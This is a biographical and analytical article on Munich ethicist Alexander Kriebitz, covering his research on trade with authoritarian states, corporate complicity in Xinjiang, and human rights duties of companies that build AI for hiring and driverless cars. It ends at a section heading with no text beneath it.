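# Alexander Kriebitz: business ethics, human rights and AI research in Munich

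## What path led Alexander Kriebitz to business ethics and AI?

Alexander Kriebitz is a political scientist in Munich who works on business ethics, the study of what companies may do for profit and what they owe the people their business affects. Most of his writing concerns human rights. He has studied how companies and governments should share the duty to uphold them and how people judge trade with authoritarian states. Since 2020, he has also published on what changes when companies build or use artificial intelligence (AI). He took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and worked at its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). His more recent papers list Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) as his affiliation. He also helps coordinate a campaign for a United Nations treaty on AI and human rights.

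### Studies and the move to TUM

The fullest record of Kriebitz's early years is a short curriculum vitae on an undated staff page of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He studied political science at the Bavarian School of Public Policy in Munich from 2011 to 2016. Between 2012 and 2017 he held student jobs at the Munich headquarters of the Christian Social Union (CSU), the conservative party that has long governed Bavaria, and at the retail performance company, a consultancy. He also interned at the Bavarian Parliament and at the Korean office of the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a political foundation close to the CSU. In 2017 he became a research associate at TUM's Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics and Global Governance, under the philosopher Christoph Lütge.

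Kriebitz's CV lists dates and employers but gives no reason for his choice of business ethics. He did an internship in Korea, and one of the articles in his dissertation, *Trading with the Enemy* (2021), is about North Korea, but he does not connect the two in the CV or in the dissertation's acknowledgements. His student job at a party's headquarters is poor evidence of his politics, then or later. The closest thing to a personal comment is in the acknowledgements, where he counts the decision to write the dissertation under Lütge among the best of his academic and working life, but does not say why he made it.

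Kriebitz's move into AI is a little easier to trace, because Lütge, who supervised his dissertation, was already working in the field. Lütge directs the IEAI and co-wrote AI4People, a 2018 ethical framework for AI. Kriebitz's first paper on AI, which Lütge also co-wrote, cites the framework repeatedly. A speaker's biography, AMS-Kongress' *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lütge*, lists a distinguished visiting professorship in Tokyo since 2020 and earlier visiting posts at Harvard, Stockholm, Taipei and Kyoto. A doctoral researcher at Lütge's chair in the late 2010s would have encountered AI ethics as a matter of course, whatever had brought him there.

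### What companies owe under the UN Guiding Principles

According to TUM, Kriebitz's project at the chair was to re-examine how states and companies share responsibility for human rights. The standard answer is in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses, including abuses by companies. Companies must respect human rights, which means that they must not infringe them and must deal with any harm in which they have a part. Victims must have access to remedy, through the courts or another procedure. The principles are not a treaty and no tribunal enforces them, but France and Germany have since passed laws that turn parts of them into duties for large companies.

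For a company, this mainly means human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find, prevent and account for harm to human rights linked to its business. Suppose a clothing company buys shirts from a factory abroad. It asks who works there and on what terms, and learns that the factory keeps its migrant workers' passports so that they cannot leave. Although the clothing company did not take the passports, buying the shirts links it to the harm. Under the Guiding Principles, it should use its influence as a customer to get the passports returned, check later that the workers still have them, and report publicly on what it did. If the factory refuses, the company should consider ending the contract, taking into account how that would affect the workers. If the company helped cause an abuse, for example by insisting on a delivery date that the factory could meet only through forced overtime,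 it is also responsible for part of the remedy. The company has to keep doing these checks because its suppliers may change.

The same reasoning applies to AI, because software has buyers as well as suppliers. In *Protecting and Realizing Human Rights in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a research brief for the IEAI, Kriebitz (2023) turns to Principle 18, under which companies should examine their operations for human rights risks. A developer following this principle would consider who will use the system and what that user could gain from misusing it. Much of Kriebitz's later work on AI starts from this idea.

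### The doctorate and its influences

Kriebitz submitted the dissertation on 23 April 2021, and the TUM School of Management accepted it on 23 August. It examines the assumptions behind disputes over trade with authoritarian states and draws on three articles, about AI and human rights, the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and North Korea. Kriebitz is a political scientist, but his degree, a Dr. rer. pol., appears on the title page as a doctorate in economics.

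TUM's staff page gives a different year, 2022, and adds that he passed with distinction. The two dates probably mark different steps, with the thesis accepted in 2021 and the degree completed in 2022, though neither document confirms this. German universities usually let a candidate use the title only after the thesis is published or deposited, which can be months after it is accepted. The staff page also places the doctorate at the School of Governance, while the title page has the School of Management. The most likely explanation is that Lütge's chair belonged to one school and the other examined the thesis.

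Besides Lütge, the scholar Kriebitz credits most is Ingo Pies, a German economist who works on ethics. Kriebitz thanks Pies for advice and for invitations to Wittenberg, and he takes the method of his dissertation from Pies and two other German writers on business ethics, Karl Homann and Andreas Suchanek. They use the practical syllogism, in which a moral conclusion rests on a normative premise about which goal matters and a causal premise about what helps or hinders that goal. Kriebitz illustrates it with the old European ban on charging interest. Defenders of the ban held that rulers should above all keep the state stable, and they believed that lending for profit set citizens against one another. An opponent could reject stability as the supreme goal or deny that lending has this effect, but only the claim about lending can be tested by evidence.

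It helps someone understand a dispute before joining it, and Kriebitz states that the dissertation offers no foundation for what anyone ought to do. He also borrows from the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North the idea that people's mental models of how the world works shape the institutions they build. In the acknowledgements, he mentions an influence from outside academia as well, employees in the sustainability and compliance departments of German companies, where much of the due diligence is done.

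Kriebitz singles out his colleague Raphael Max, whose organisational skill and conversation he calls decisive for finishing the thesis. Max also co-wrote the Xinjiang article with him. By 2025 Max had moved to the University of Hohenheim, near Stuttgart, and was commenting on drafts for the treaty campaign. Anna Lena Hunkenschroer, a doctoral researcher with Lütge and another co-author from the TUM years, wrote with Kriebitz on the use of AI in hiring.

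### The IEAI and its money

The IEAI, a research institute within TUM, publishes studies and short briefs on the ethics of AI and brings academics together with officials and companies at conferences. Lütge is its director and Caitlin Corrigan its executive director. In January 2019, Facebook announced a grant of 7.5 million dollars over five years to found the institute.

A year later, Kriebitz and Lütge (2020) asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* what human rights obligations mean for companies that develop and use AI. Lütge disclosed in the paper that, as a TUM professor and director of the IEAI, he had received project funding from Facebook, Fujitsu and Huawei for research on AI and ethics. Kriebitz declared no conflict of interest.

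Both declarations can be accurate. An author declares his own interests, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that any of the three companies paid Kriebitz or influenced the text. But he was a research associate at the chair of a professor whose projects those companies funded, and the paper was about the duties of companies like them. That is a reason to read its arguments carefully, though it does not show that they are wrong. Kriebitz's 2023 brief, which the IEAI published, is some evidence against the suspicion that the money bought silence. In it, he condemns face recognition aimed at Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority of Xinjiang, and cites a *Washington Post* report that Huawei had tested such software, though he names the company only in the list of references. Facebook's five-year funding period has since ended, and the 2020 declaration does not show who funds the institute today.

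### From TUM to LMU

In October 2024, IEAI (2024) described Kriebitz as one of its researchers and named him as its representative at Geneva Peace Week. In February 2025, the AI Ethics Lab (2025), a group at Rutgers University in the United States, announced the white paper that sets out the case for the treaty and listed Kriebitz among the contributors, with LMU as his affiliation. The lab's undated profile of him describes him as both an IEAI researcher and an LMU postdoctoral fellow, so he either changed university in the winter of 2024–25 or held both positions for a while.

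After that the evidence points to LMU. In its report on a meeting in South Africa in August 2025, the IEAI thanked "Alexander Kriebitz (LMU)", and an institute has little reason to list its own researcher under another university. The most recent dated statement of his affiliation, from December 2025, is in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025), which lists him under LMU, with an LMU email address, and Corrigan under the IEAI. The paper does not give his department or job title, and only the undated Rutgers profile calls him a "postdoctoral fellow". He still works with his old colleagues. The IEAI's *Successful Roundtable on AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape* (2026) names Kriebitz, Lütge and Corrigan among the organisers of a meeting in Munich on 21 May 2026, but does not give a university for any of them.

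*Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a white paper edited by Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), credits LMU's Chair of Systematic Theology with support. This does not mean that Kriebitz belongs to that chair. The support probably came through Stefanos Athanasiou of LMU, who is listed as a contributor. He holds a chair of systematic theology in Orthodox theology there, according to the Catholic Academy in Bavaria's speaker's page, *Prof. Dr. Erzpriester Stefanos Athanasiou*.

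Kriebitz has also taught outside Munich. An undated biography, *Alexander Kriebitz*, on the academic symposium website Syndicate, says he has taught at EPITA, an engineering school in Paris, and at the University of Applied Sciences for Management and Communication in Vienna. It calls him a postdoctoral researcher at TUM, so it may well predate his move to LMU, and it is unclear whether he still teaches at either school.

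The treaty campaign has brought Kriebitz collaborators from outside TUM. Corrigan led and coordinated the white paper with him. Dirk Brand of Stellenbosch University contributed to it and helped Kriebitz organise the South African meeting. Nathan Walker, of the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers, joined after a summit in Munich in July 2024, and Kriebitz is a co-editor of the lab's AI & Human Rights Index. The lab thanks Michael Santoro of Santa Clara University in California, among others, for comments on the white paper. Kriebitz and Lütge had already cited Santoro's book on global capitalism and human rights in China in 2020.

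## What did Kriebitz's doctoral work say about trade with authoritarian states?

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Kriebitz asks why people disagree so sharply about trade with "non-democracies", his term for authoritarian regimes, dictatorships and rogue states. Some believe that morality forbids doing business with them, while others believe that trade with every kind of government keeps the peace and helps poor countries develop. Kriebitz uses the practical syllogism to separate the goal behind each position from the theory of how trade affects that goal.

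### Goals and causes

Kriebitz starts by distinguishing realist goals from idealist ones. Realists, as he uses the word, want a state to trade wherever that serves its interests, whoever governs the other country. Idealists hold governments to principles that outrank national interest, and he finds three idealist goals in the UN Charter: peace, human rights and social development. People who share a goal may still disagree about what it requires. Kant thought that states keep the peace by staying out of one another's affairs, while the American philosopher John Rawls wanted peaceful states to contain aggressive ones.

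For each goal, Kriebitz then compares an optimistic theory of trade with a pessimistic one. Trade may spread technology and reduce poverty, as its defenders say it did in China and Vietnam, or the gains may go to multinationals and corrupt elites. It may make war too costly for countries that depend on each other, or it may pay for a dictator's weapons.

His account of the dispute over democracy and human rights, between "change through trade" and "change through confrontation", shows how the method works. Suppose two members of parliament must vote on a trade agreement with a dictatorship, and both want its citizens to be freer. One of them reasons like this:

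1. Trade policy should improve human rights in the partner country.
2. More trade improves human rights there.
3. Therefore, parliament should approve the agreement.

The other accepts line 1 but thinks that more trade makes human rights worse, and so votes against.

Supporters of trade expect foreign investment to give local officials more freedom, because a central government cannot manage every project itself. They also expect contact with the outside world to spread respect for individual rights. Bill Clinton defended trade with China in similar terms in 2000. Opponents expect companies under the regime's control to take the profits and strengthen its hold on power. They argue that cutting trade makes repression expensive, and usually cite Rhodesia and South Africa as cases where outside pressure worked.

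Both sides need evidence about what trade does, since neither can win the argument by showing more concern for the dictatorship's citizens. Kriebitz warns that this evidence is hard to interpret, because the theories cover different lengths of time and it is difficult to show that trade caused a political change that came after it.

The method is less useful when someone wants sanctions purely as punishment. A legislator who thinks a government of torturers deserves sanctions, whatever they achieve, does not need line 2. Kriebitz acknowledges that some positions make no causal claim. An opponent of such a position can dispute only its goal.

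### Where people part

According to Kriebitz, people judge trade differently partly because they disagree about whether to punish wrongdoers or improve the world, and about whether norms are universal or bind only the states that have accepted them. Someone who thinks states are bound only by what they have consented to will find it hard to justify sanctions over a treaty the target never signed.

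People also rank rights differently. If sanctions force a regime to release political prisoners but leave many families poorer, someone who puts political rights first may call that progress, while someone who puts economic rights first may call it a failure. Supporters of sanctions also usually expect results fairly soon, whereas Kant expected commerce to change nations slowly. Observers may therefore disagree about whether ten years of trade without reform is a refutation or an early stage. This is a weakness in "change through trade", since no evidence can count against it until its defenders say how long they are prepared to wait.

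Kriebitz also asks how much weight a government should give to foreigners' interests compared with those of its own citizens, and whether commerce and morality are compatible at all. Someone who thinks trade inherently exploits the weaker side will also object to much of the trade between democracies.

Several of these questions mix fact and value, and Kriebitz is most useful when he separates them. Research can help show whether punishing a regime also hurts the people living under it, but not how much harm to them is acceptable.

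Kriebitz points out that dividing states into democracies and non-democracies is crude, because democracies also violate human rights, while some non-democracies achieve economic growth and some are less likely to go to war. Reliable information about places such as Myanmar, North Korea, Sudan and Xinjiang is also scarce. He therefore suggests more restraint in moral judgments about trade with authoritarian states. He also suggests that policymakers apply a principle of proportionality, weighing all the norms and vital interests that a measure affects.

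He calls both suggestions preliminary, and they fit awkwardly with his earlier statement that the thesis does not tell anyone what to do. Proportionality is itself a norm, and analysing other people's arguments cannot establish it. Uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before imposing sanctions, but also before signing a contract with a dictatorship, so it does not favour either side.

### North Korea: technology on the regime's terms

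In the dissertation's articles on North Korea and Xinjiang, Kriebitz looks at particular places and is readier to take a position.

In the first of these, published in autumn 2020, he examined what North Korea's leaders hoped to gain from foreign investment. He read articles in *Rodong Sinmun*, the ruling party's newspaper, and papers by North Korean researchers in the journal of Kim Il-sung University, along with data from international organisations. He concluded that the elite knows it needs foreign companies to obtain new technology and prioritises investment in technology-intensive industries. It also fears that depending too much on outsiders would threaten the country's self-reliance. State publications are good evidence of official policy, but much weaker evidence of what officials privately believe.

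In North Korean Review's *Interview with Alexander Kriebitz on the Knowledge Economy and FDI* (2021), Kriebitz said that North Korean scholars do not dispute the goal of an economy built on knowledge and technology, but debate what part foreign investment should play in it. The leadership wants technology from Russia and the West as well as from China, to avoid depending on Beijing. China has reason to limit the technology it shares, because anything that strengthens North Korea's army could damage Chinese interests in the region. United Nations sanctions from 2017 have also impeded new joint ventures.

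Kriebitz did not expect North Korea's political system to change, even if relations with the West improved and investment rose substantially. Foreign investment benefited the wider economy in China and Vietnam, but North Korea directs it to businesses tied to the regime, and the regime keeps the gains. Even its start-ups are largely offshoots of state companies and universities.

If he is right, "change through trade" is doubtful as a general rule. The theory depends on money and ideas reaching people whom the state does not control, and a government that understands this can write its investment rules to prevent it. The members of parliament in the example above would then have to ask who will receive the investment, not only how much there will be.

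Kriebitz still sees an opportunity, because isolated governments badly want modern technology, so democracies could offer it in return for disarmament or better treatment of citizens. He recognises that the same technology could strengthen the army or help the regime repress people. A government can also restart a weapons programme after a deal, when it already has know-how that nobody can take back. Negotiators would probably have to release the technology in stages.

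### Xinjiang: who gains from repression

China is much harder to isolate than North Korea. The Xinjiang article, which Kriebitz and Raphael Max published in May 2020, covers the decade to 2019. By then, the Chinese authorities were holding perhaps a million people, most of them Uyghurs, in what they called vocational training centres.

Kriebitz and Max judge the situation by two standards. For governments, they use the Responsibility to Protect, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2005. It obliges every state to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they read it as allowing other governments to pressure a state that fails to do so. For companies, they use the UN Guiding Principles, but find them vague about what to do when local law conflicts with human rights.

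They then identify who benefits from the status quo. The central government wants control of a region with about 40 per cent of China's coal and an important land route to Central Asia. Han Chinese settlers gain when employers and officials shut Uyghurs out of jobs and subsidies. Security companies win public contracts and can develop face recognition with almost unrestricted access to people's data. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a vast state organisation with military roots, has interests in farming, textiles and construction, and profits from forced labour.

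Kriebitz and Max also link the growth of forced labour to the cotton market. In 2014, the Chinese government exposed the country's cotton growers to world prices, which put pressure on them to cut labour costs. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that cotton prices had much to do with the camps, and Kriebitz and Max give more weight to security and political control.

By this analysis, the test for sanctions is whether they make repression less profitable for the people who gain from it. Smart sanctions target particular people and organisations, for example through a visa ban on an official with family and property abroad. In the dissertation, Kriebitz reports that such sanctions might meet the test by raising costs for the regional government and making parts of the exploitative economy less lucrative. He expects uncoordinated measures to fail.

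The dissertation and the article differ in emphasis on whether companies should leave. In the dissertation, Kriebitz writes that "comprehensive divestment is more likely to harm the local population". In the article, he and Max apply that warning to broad sanctions, but say that leaving may be the only way for companies to avoid complicity, especially textile businesses and those close to the local administration or state-owned enterprises. The two positions are compatible, since one company may have a duty to leave even if the departure of every foreign company would make local people poorer. But someone who reads only the dissertation's summary will think Kriebitz was more opposed to leaving than he was.

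### Structural complicity

Kriebitz returned to the subject in November 2023 in a talk at the University of Würzburg, *Xinjiang in the Spotlight of Emerging Supply Chain Legislation* (Kriebitz, 2023), where he discussed the moral and legal position of German companies in the region. Four months later, Kriebitz and Max (2024) proposed adding the term "structural complicity" to the debate on business and human rights in *Corporate Involvement in Human Rights Abuse and German Companies in Xinjiang*.

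A company is directly complicit, in the usual sense, when it knowingly helps someone else commit an abuse, for example by selling surveillance cameras to a detention camp. Many foreign companies in Xinjiang would not be complicit in this sense. But a chemical producer that forces nobody to work may still share a business with a partner that helps the authorities repress Uyghurs. The word "structural" suggests this looser kind of responsibility, which a company can bear without any particular guilty act because of its place in an economy that depends partly on repression.

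Kriebitz and Max had already described such connections in 2020. They wrote that foreign investors in Xinjiang brought in Han Chinese specialists from other provinces and helped Beijing present life there as normal. If the new term refers to these connections, it builds on their earlier position. It is harder to reconcile with the dissertation's warning about divestment, because a company that treated its own workers well could still be structurally complicit. But calling a company complicit does not settle whether it should leave, or stay and try to repair the harm.

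Anyone who accuses a company of structural complicity also has to say how close to the abuse is too close, or the charge would fit almost any business that trades with China. In written testimony to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, Hennig began with 19 German companies that had ties to Xinjiang. The list fell to eight after a comparison with more detailed studies that linked such ties to possible forced labour. Hennig cautioned that a tie does not automatically mean a risk of complicity and gave a minority holding of Lufthansa's as an example.

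### Staying or leaving

The strongest objection to staying in Xinjiang is that a company there cannot find out what harm it is involved in. In its policy paper *Confronting systemic human rights violations*, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) in Berlin argues that no due diligence can effectively identify or prevent forced labour when the state itself imposes it.

Volkswagen's experience supports this. In 2023, the carmaker commissioned an audit of a Xinjiang plant owned by its joint venture with SAIC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. The auditors reported no evidence of forced labour, but the German official in charge admitted they had relied on documents and had not interviewed workers, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). He said interviews could be dangerous and that workers who feared retaliation would be unlikely to report abuse anyway. In a May 2023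 statement, Human Rights Watch (2024) had dismissed audits in Xinjiang as unreliable because of the government's surveillance and repression.

The best argument against leaving, which Kriebitz makes in his dissertation, is that it may harm local people. Workers can lose their jobs, and a new owner may care less about how it treats them. Kriebitz and Max's own findings weaken this argument in Xinjiang, where they report that employers already discriminate against Uyghurs and that foreign companies have very little bargaining power with Beijing. A company that wants to stay for the sake of local people should be able to show that Uyghurs benefit from its presence, but the conditions that prevent a reliable audit also make this almost impossible to prove. The case for leaving therefore looks stronger for a single company.

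Whether leaving changes government policy probably depends on companies acting together. ECCHR cites the boycott of Uzbek cotton, which international brands and retailers maintained from 2011 to 2022 because the state forced people to work in the harvest. Uzbekistan, however, has far less economic weight than China.

Both German companies at the centre of the dispute have moved to leave Xinjiang. In February 2024, some weeks before Kriebitz and Max published their article, the chemical company BASF announced that it would speed up the sale of its shares in two joint ventures in Korla, after German media linked its local partner to human rights abuses. In Radio Free Asia's *BASF’s exit from Xinjiang ventures may prompt more to follow*, a BASF spokesperson called the alleged conduct contrary to the company's values and stressed that its own employees had not taken part. BASF thus denied direct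 complicity but treated the connection as reason enough to leave.

Days later, amid reports that forced labour was used to build a test track, Volkswagen said it was reviewing its own partnership in the region. A *Financial Times* opinion article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called this a rare chance to get out. Foreign investment in China had fallen to its lowest level in 30 years, and the economist Max Zenglein argued that punishing two of the country's biggest foreign investors would send the wrong signal. By December 2024, Volkswagen's joint venture had decided to sell its sites in Xinjiang. Volkswagen cited "economic reasons" and has long denied any risk of forced labour there.

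## What does Kriebitz think companies owe people affected by their AI?

Kriebitz thinks companies may build and use AI but must ensure that its data, results and purpose do not violate anyone's rights. He began developing this view with Lütge in an article in the *Business and Human Rights Journal* in February 2020, three months before the article on Xinjiang. Kriebitz was the lead author and, according to the appendix of his dissertation, developed the article's structure and conceptual framework.

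### A technology with good and bad uses

Kriebitz and Lütge treat AI as a dual-use good, a technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Face recognition, for example, can help find a missing child or track members of a persecuted minority. They don't treat AI as inherently in conflict with human rights and autonomy, which would make it unacceptable whatever the safeguards. What a company owes people therefore depends on what it builds, from what data and for whom.

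Autonomy is harder to deal with, because anyone who lets a machine decide gives up some control. The AI4People framework addresses this with "meta-autonomy", the voluntary decision to hand certain choices to a machine. Kriebitz later used the idea in his work on hiring. It fits the manager who installs the software much better than the job applicant, because the applicant never chose to delegate anything.

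AI can also advance social rights. Kriebitz and Lütge connect beneficence, the AI ethics principle that AI should do good, with economic and social rights such as the right to health, and with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. On this view, software that helps a poor country's clinics diagnose illness helps people enjoy a right they already have in law, which goes beyond avoiding a violation.

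It is less clear that a company owes anyone such software. Kriebitz and Lütge acknowledge in a footnote that some thinkers, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick, deny that human rights have much of an economic side. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect rights, which they can do without making anything useful. The argument from social rights gives governments a reason to permit AI and perhaps to pay for it, but is weak grounds for a corporate duty.

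### Four kinds of conflict

In his dissertation, Kriebitz sorts the conflicts between AI and human rights in the 2020 article into four kinds.

An AI system's input may violate rights. Suppose the police build a system that identifies suspects from DNA samples, including samples from people who were never convicted. This harms those people's privacy even before the system produces a match. Kriebitz and Lütge cite research on Britain's national DNA database, which raised this kind of worry.

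An AI system's output may violate rights even if nobody intended it. In his 2023 research brief, Kriebitz describes American software for allocating health care. Its developers assumed that people who spent more on their health were sicker. African Americans had less money to spend, so the software underestimated how ill they were. The developers owed it to these patients to check whether the assumption held for everyone.

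Using AI may itself conflict with rights, even when the data and the answers are sound. If a judge relies on software that nobody can explain, the defendant cannot find out why the case went badly or properly challenge the result. Kriebitz warns in the brief that AI in courts can violate the right to a remedy, even when the intentions behind it are good.

Finally, someone may use AI to violate rights, as the Chinese authorities did with face recognition aimed at Uyghurs. An employer does the same on a smaller scale with software that searches applicants' social media for signs that they belong to a trade union.

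Kriebitz holds that neither corporate ethics nor AI ethics can settle what to do about deliberate abuse, especially when the technology goes to governments with poor human rights records. More testing doesn't help, because accurate face recognition makes persecution more efficient. A company can refuse an order for software that identifies Uyghurs, but a hospital and a secret police force may use the same image-recognition tools, and one company cannot decide how much technology a whole country should receive. Kriebitz therefore wants a wider debate about the ethical and legal limits of technology transfer, a problem he also encountered in his work on North Korea.

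In the 2023 brief, Kriebitz calls a customer's motives for misusing a product "toxic incentives". A developer who finds such a motive and sells the product anyway can hardly blame only the customer for the misuse.

### Hiring by software

Hiring is an ordinary business activity in which these duties apply. In *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?*, Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022) ask whether using AI to choose staff violates human rights inherently, whatever the circumstances, or only contingently, when a company does it badly. The tools they discuss improve the wording of job advertisements, sort CVs, analyse video interviews and test applicants with games. A commonly cited example of the risks is a hiring program tested by Amazon, which systematically discriminated against women.

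Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz test such tools against five principles: validity, autonomy, nondiscrimination, privacy and transparency. They derive these principles from the rights of employers and applicants.

Validity means that the tool must pick suitable people. It rests on the employer's right to property, but it also protects applicants, because a tool that does not work rejects people for no good reason. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz hold that using AI is unethical unless it does better than traditional hiring. Critics object that software cannot judge charisma, motivation or fit with a team, and that many tools have no scientific validation. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz answer that employers already sort CVs by grades and months of experience, and that formulas generally predict better than people do. They conclude that validity depends on the task, and would leave human interviewers to judge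 social skills and team fit.

That conclusion doesn't meet their own standard. They give reasons to think that AI could do better than recruiters, but little evidence that the tools on sale in 2022 did. Frida Polli, who co-wrote one of the articles they cite for AI's accuracy, was running a company that sold such tools.

Autonomy matters for both applicants and recruiters. An applicant who talks only to software cannot get to know future colleagues, and may learn to recite the words the software rewards. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz reply that applicants always depend on other people's decisions and adapt to human interviewers too. They think recruiters have enough autonomy if they make the final decision and understand the reasons behind the software's recommendation. But a recruiter may never see the applicants the software rejects in the first round. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz suggest that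 a person re-examine a random sample of them, which is probably the most useful practical idea in the paper.

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz argue that software gets its bias from people, through its data or programming, and that a company can find and remove this bias more easily than a recruiter's prejudice. Critics fear that a biased program will apply the same prejudice to every applicant. A game that needs two hands, or software that scores voice and movement, can also mark disabled applicants down for reasons unrelated to the job. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz fully accept this concern and want companies to validate their tools for disabled applicants. They also argue that a company must prove its software does not discriminate, even if the company cannot trace every decision.

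Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz are least convincing on privacy. Face recognition and prediction software may reveal an applicant's sexual orientation or likelihood of becoming pregnant. They would let companies collect only data relevant to the job, and only with the applicant's consent. They admit that someone who needs work can hardly refuse, but reply that this was already true before AI. This reply is weak because AI lets employers learn much more about applicants than they could before.

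They take transparency to mean that applicants have a right to know what data the software uses and how it judges them. They do not ask companies to explain every decision fully, since a human interviewer could not do that either, but a company may still have to use a simpler program so that it can explain the results. They also want companies to publish cases of discrimination and the number of complaints.

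Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz find no inherent conflict between AI in hiring and any of the five principles. This is a modest result, because few technologies violate rights in all circumstances. They also concede that a very strict reading of autonomy, privacy or transparency would change this finding. Their conditions for using AI in hiring matter more. A company has to audit its tools, limit the data it collects, explain its criteria and leave the hiring decision to a person.

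Some of this has dated because both the technology and the law have changed. In 2022, Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz accepted that software could not understand complex emotions such as regret or pride. Today's language models can follow a long interview and pick up a good deal of nuance, though this does not prove that they can predict who will do a job well. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality and human oversight. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

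### Driverless cars

A bad decision by a self-driving car can kill someone, and Germany has made more of the rules for these cars itself. Its Act on Autonomous Driving, passed in July 2021, was the first comprehensive national law on "level four" vehicles, which can drive without a human driver within a defined area. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge examine which questions the law settles and which it leaves to others. Lütge had served on the government's ethics commission on automated driving, whose 2017 report shaped the act.

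The act requires a person to provide "technical oversight". This supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve certain manoeuvres remotely, over a stable and secure connection, but does not have to watch it constantly. If there is a fault, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach and turn on its hazard lights. The owner is responsible for maintenance, and the manufacturer must assess risks and detect hacking. The vehicle also needs an accident-avoidance system that puts human life before property. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not choose between people based on their personal characteristics.

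Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act does not define "personal characteristics". If a car must hit either a pedestrian who is crossing illegally or one who is obeying the law, it is unclear whether the car may take the violation into account, because breaking a traffic rule is not a trait like age or sex. It is also unclear whether the act allows a car to hit one person to spare five. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act probably follows the view, associated with Kant and the German Constitutional Court, that nobody may offset one human life against others. They want the state to make this explicit, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide it.

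The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair, who analysed the same law in 2023, agrees that manufacturers should not decide, but argues that the act lets them do so by not setting a rule. If a car cannot stop and has five people ahead and one to the side, the programmer has to decide what it does unless the law prescribes it.

Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group. A programmer chooses before anyone knows which group they might be in, so a rule that saves more people could be in everyone's interest. A court, by contrast, judges a driver after the accident, when everyone knows who died. Kirchmair adds that real cars will mostly compare probabilities of harm and seldom have to choose between certain deaths.

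The obvious objection is that the person at the side was in no danger until the car turned. The German ethics commission accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but ruled out sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. Kirchmair's argument is persuasive when the car already threatens everyone involved, but much harder to accept when the car would have to turn towards a bystander.

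Kriebitz and colleagues did not think the matter urgent in 2022, because the act allowed such vehicles only in limited areas and mainly for public transport and companies. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the matter is harder to put off. A German decree of June 2022, which came after their paper, forbids manufacturers to put the safety of a car's occupants above that of other people on the road. EU rules from August 2022 contain the same principle. Neither has an express rule on whether a car should spare the larger group.

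Companies must also decide how much to publish about accidents, because openness builds trust but technical details can help hackers. In cars that share the driving with a person, designers must make it obvious who is in control and let the driver take over. Kriebitz and colleagues think legislators can hardly standardise all this alone. They want companies to consider ethics from the start of development and to work out standards with governments, security experts and consumer groups.

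### Human rights or ethics?

In April 2023, a year after the driving paper, Kriebitz put more weight on human rights. His brief reports two complaints about AI ethics, that its principles are vague and that non-binding standards are difficult to enforce. A company that promises "fairness", for example, can largely decide what the word means. Human rights are already part of treaties and constitutions, and courts have long experience of interpreting them. Saslow and Lorenz (2019) had already criticised the focus on ethical AI in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* for failing to address privacy and discrimination. Kriebitz still works on ethics too, and his publications include papers on health robotics, health apps and a Ghanaian view of AI ethics.

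Kriebitz acknowledges that human rights are complicated. A government considering compulsory vaccination, for example, has to weigh its duty to prevent a health crisis against people's right to decide what happens to their bodies. The usual test is whether the interference is proportionate to the harm it prevents. Some rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, cannot be weighed this way. Courts and public authorities are used to making these judgments, but companies are not. Kriebitz calls the task "enormous" for companies, which may not know in advance whether a product will violate someone's rights.

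To make it manageable, he asks companies to check a system's purpose, the process by which it reaches decisions, and its outcomes. This is easier to use than the 2020 scheme, but it no longer treats input as a separate category. The brief mentions biased data as a cause of bad outcomes, yet a company could build a fair and useful product from data it had no right to collect. The brief is also confusing about process, because it treats "non-deterministic" systems as the ones nobody can explain, when a neural network can give the same answer every time and still be impossible to explain.

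A deeper difficulty with relying on human rights is that the treaties were written to bind states. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, points out that businesses have no binding obligations under international human rights law. The UN Guiding Principles address companies, but they are voluntary too. They also cover every kind of business, so Lane finds that they offer AI companies only limited guidance. Both complaints about AI ethics therefore apply to some degree to the standard Kriebitz prefers.

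Lane nevertheless prefers human rights as the standard too. States have agreed on them, and human rights law gives some guidance on how to balance them and stresses accountability and remedies for victims. Someone in Germany who suspects that hiring software rejected her because she is a woman can invoke the General Act on Equal Treatment, which turns the right to equality into a duty for employers. A company's ethics code gives her no comparable claim. Human rights are therefore the better standard, but people can enforce them against a company only where a state has written them into its own law.

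European law has moved unevenly in this direction since Lane and Kriebitz wrote. The AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Most private employers that use hiring software do not have to do this. The EU also adopted a directive on corporate due diligence in 2024, but has since delayed and narrowed it. In the brief, Kriebitz criticised the draft AI Act for leaving out seemingly harmless software that customers might use for abuses in conflict regions. The final act does little about this, because it mainly covers AI sold or used in the EU and does not stop a European company from selling a banned system elsewhere.

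## What is the Munich Convention on AI, and how far has it got?

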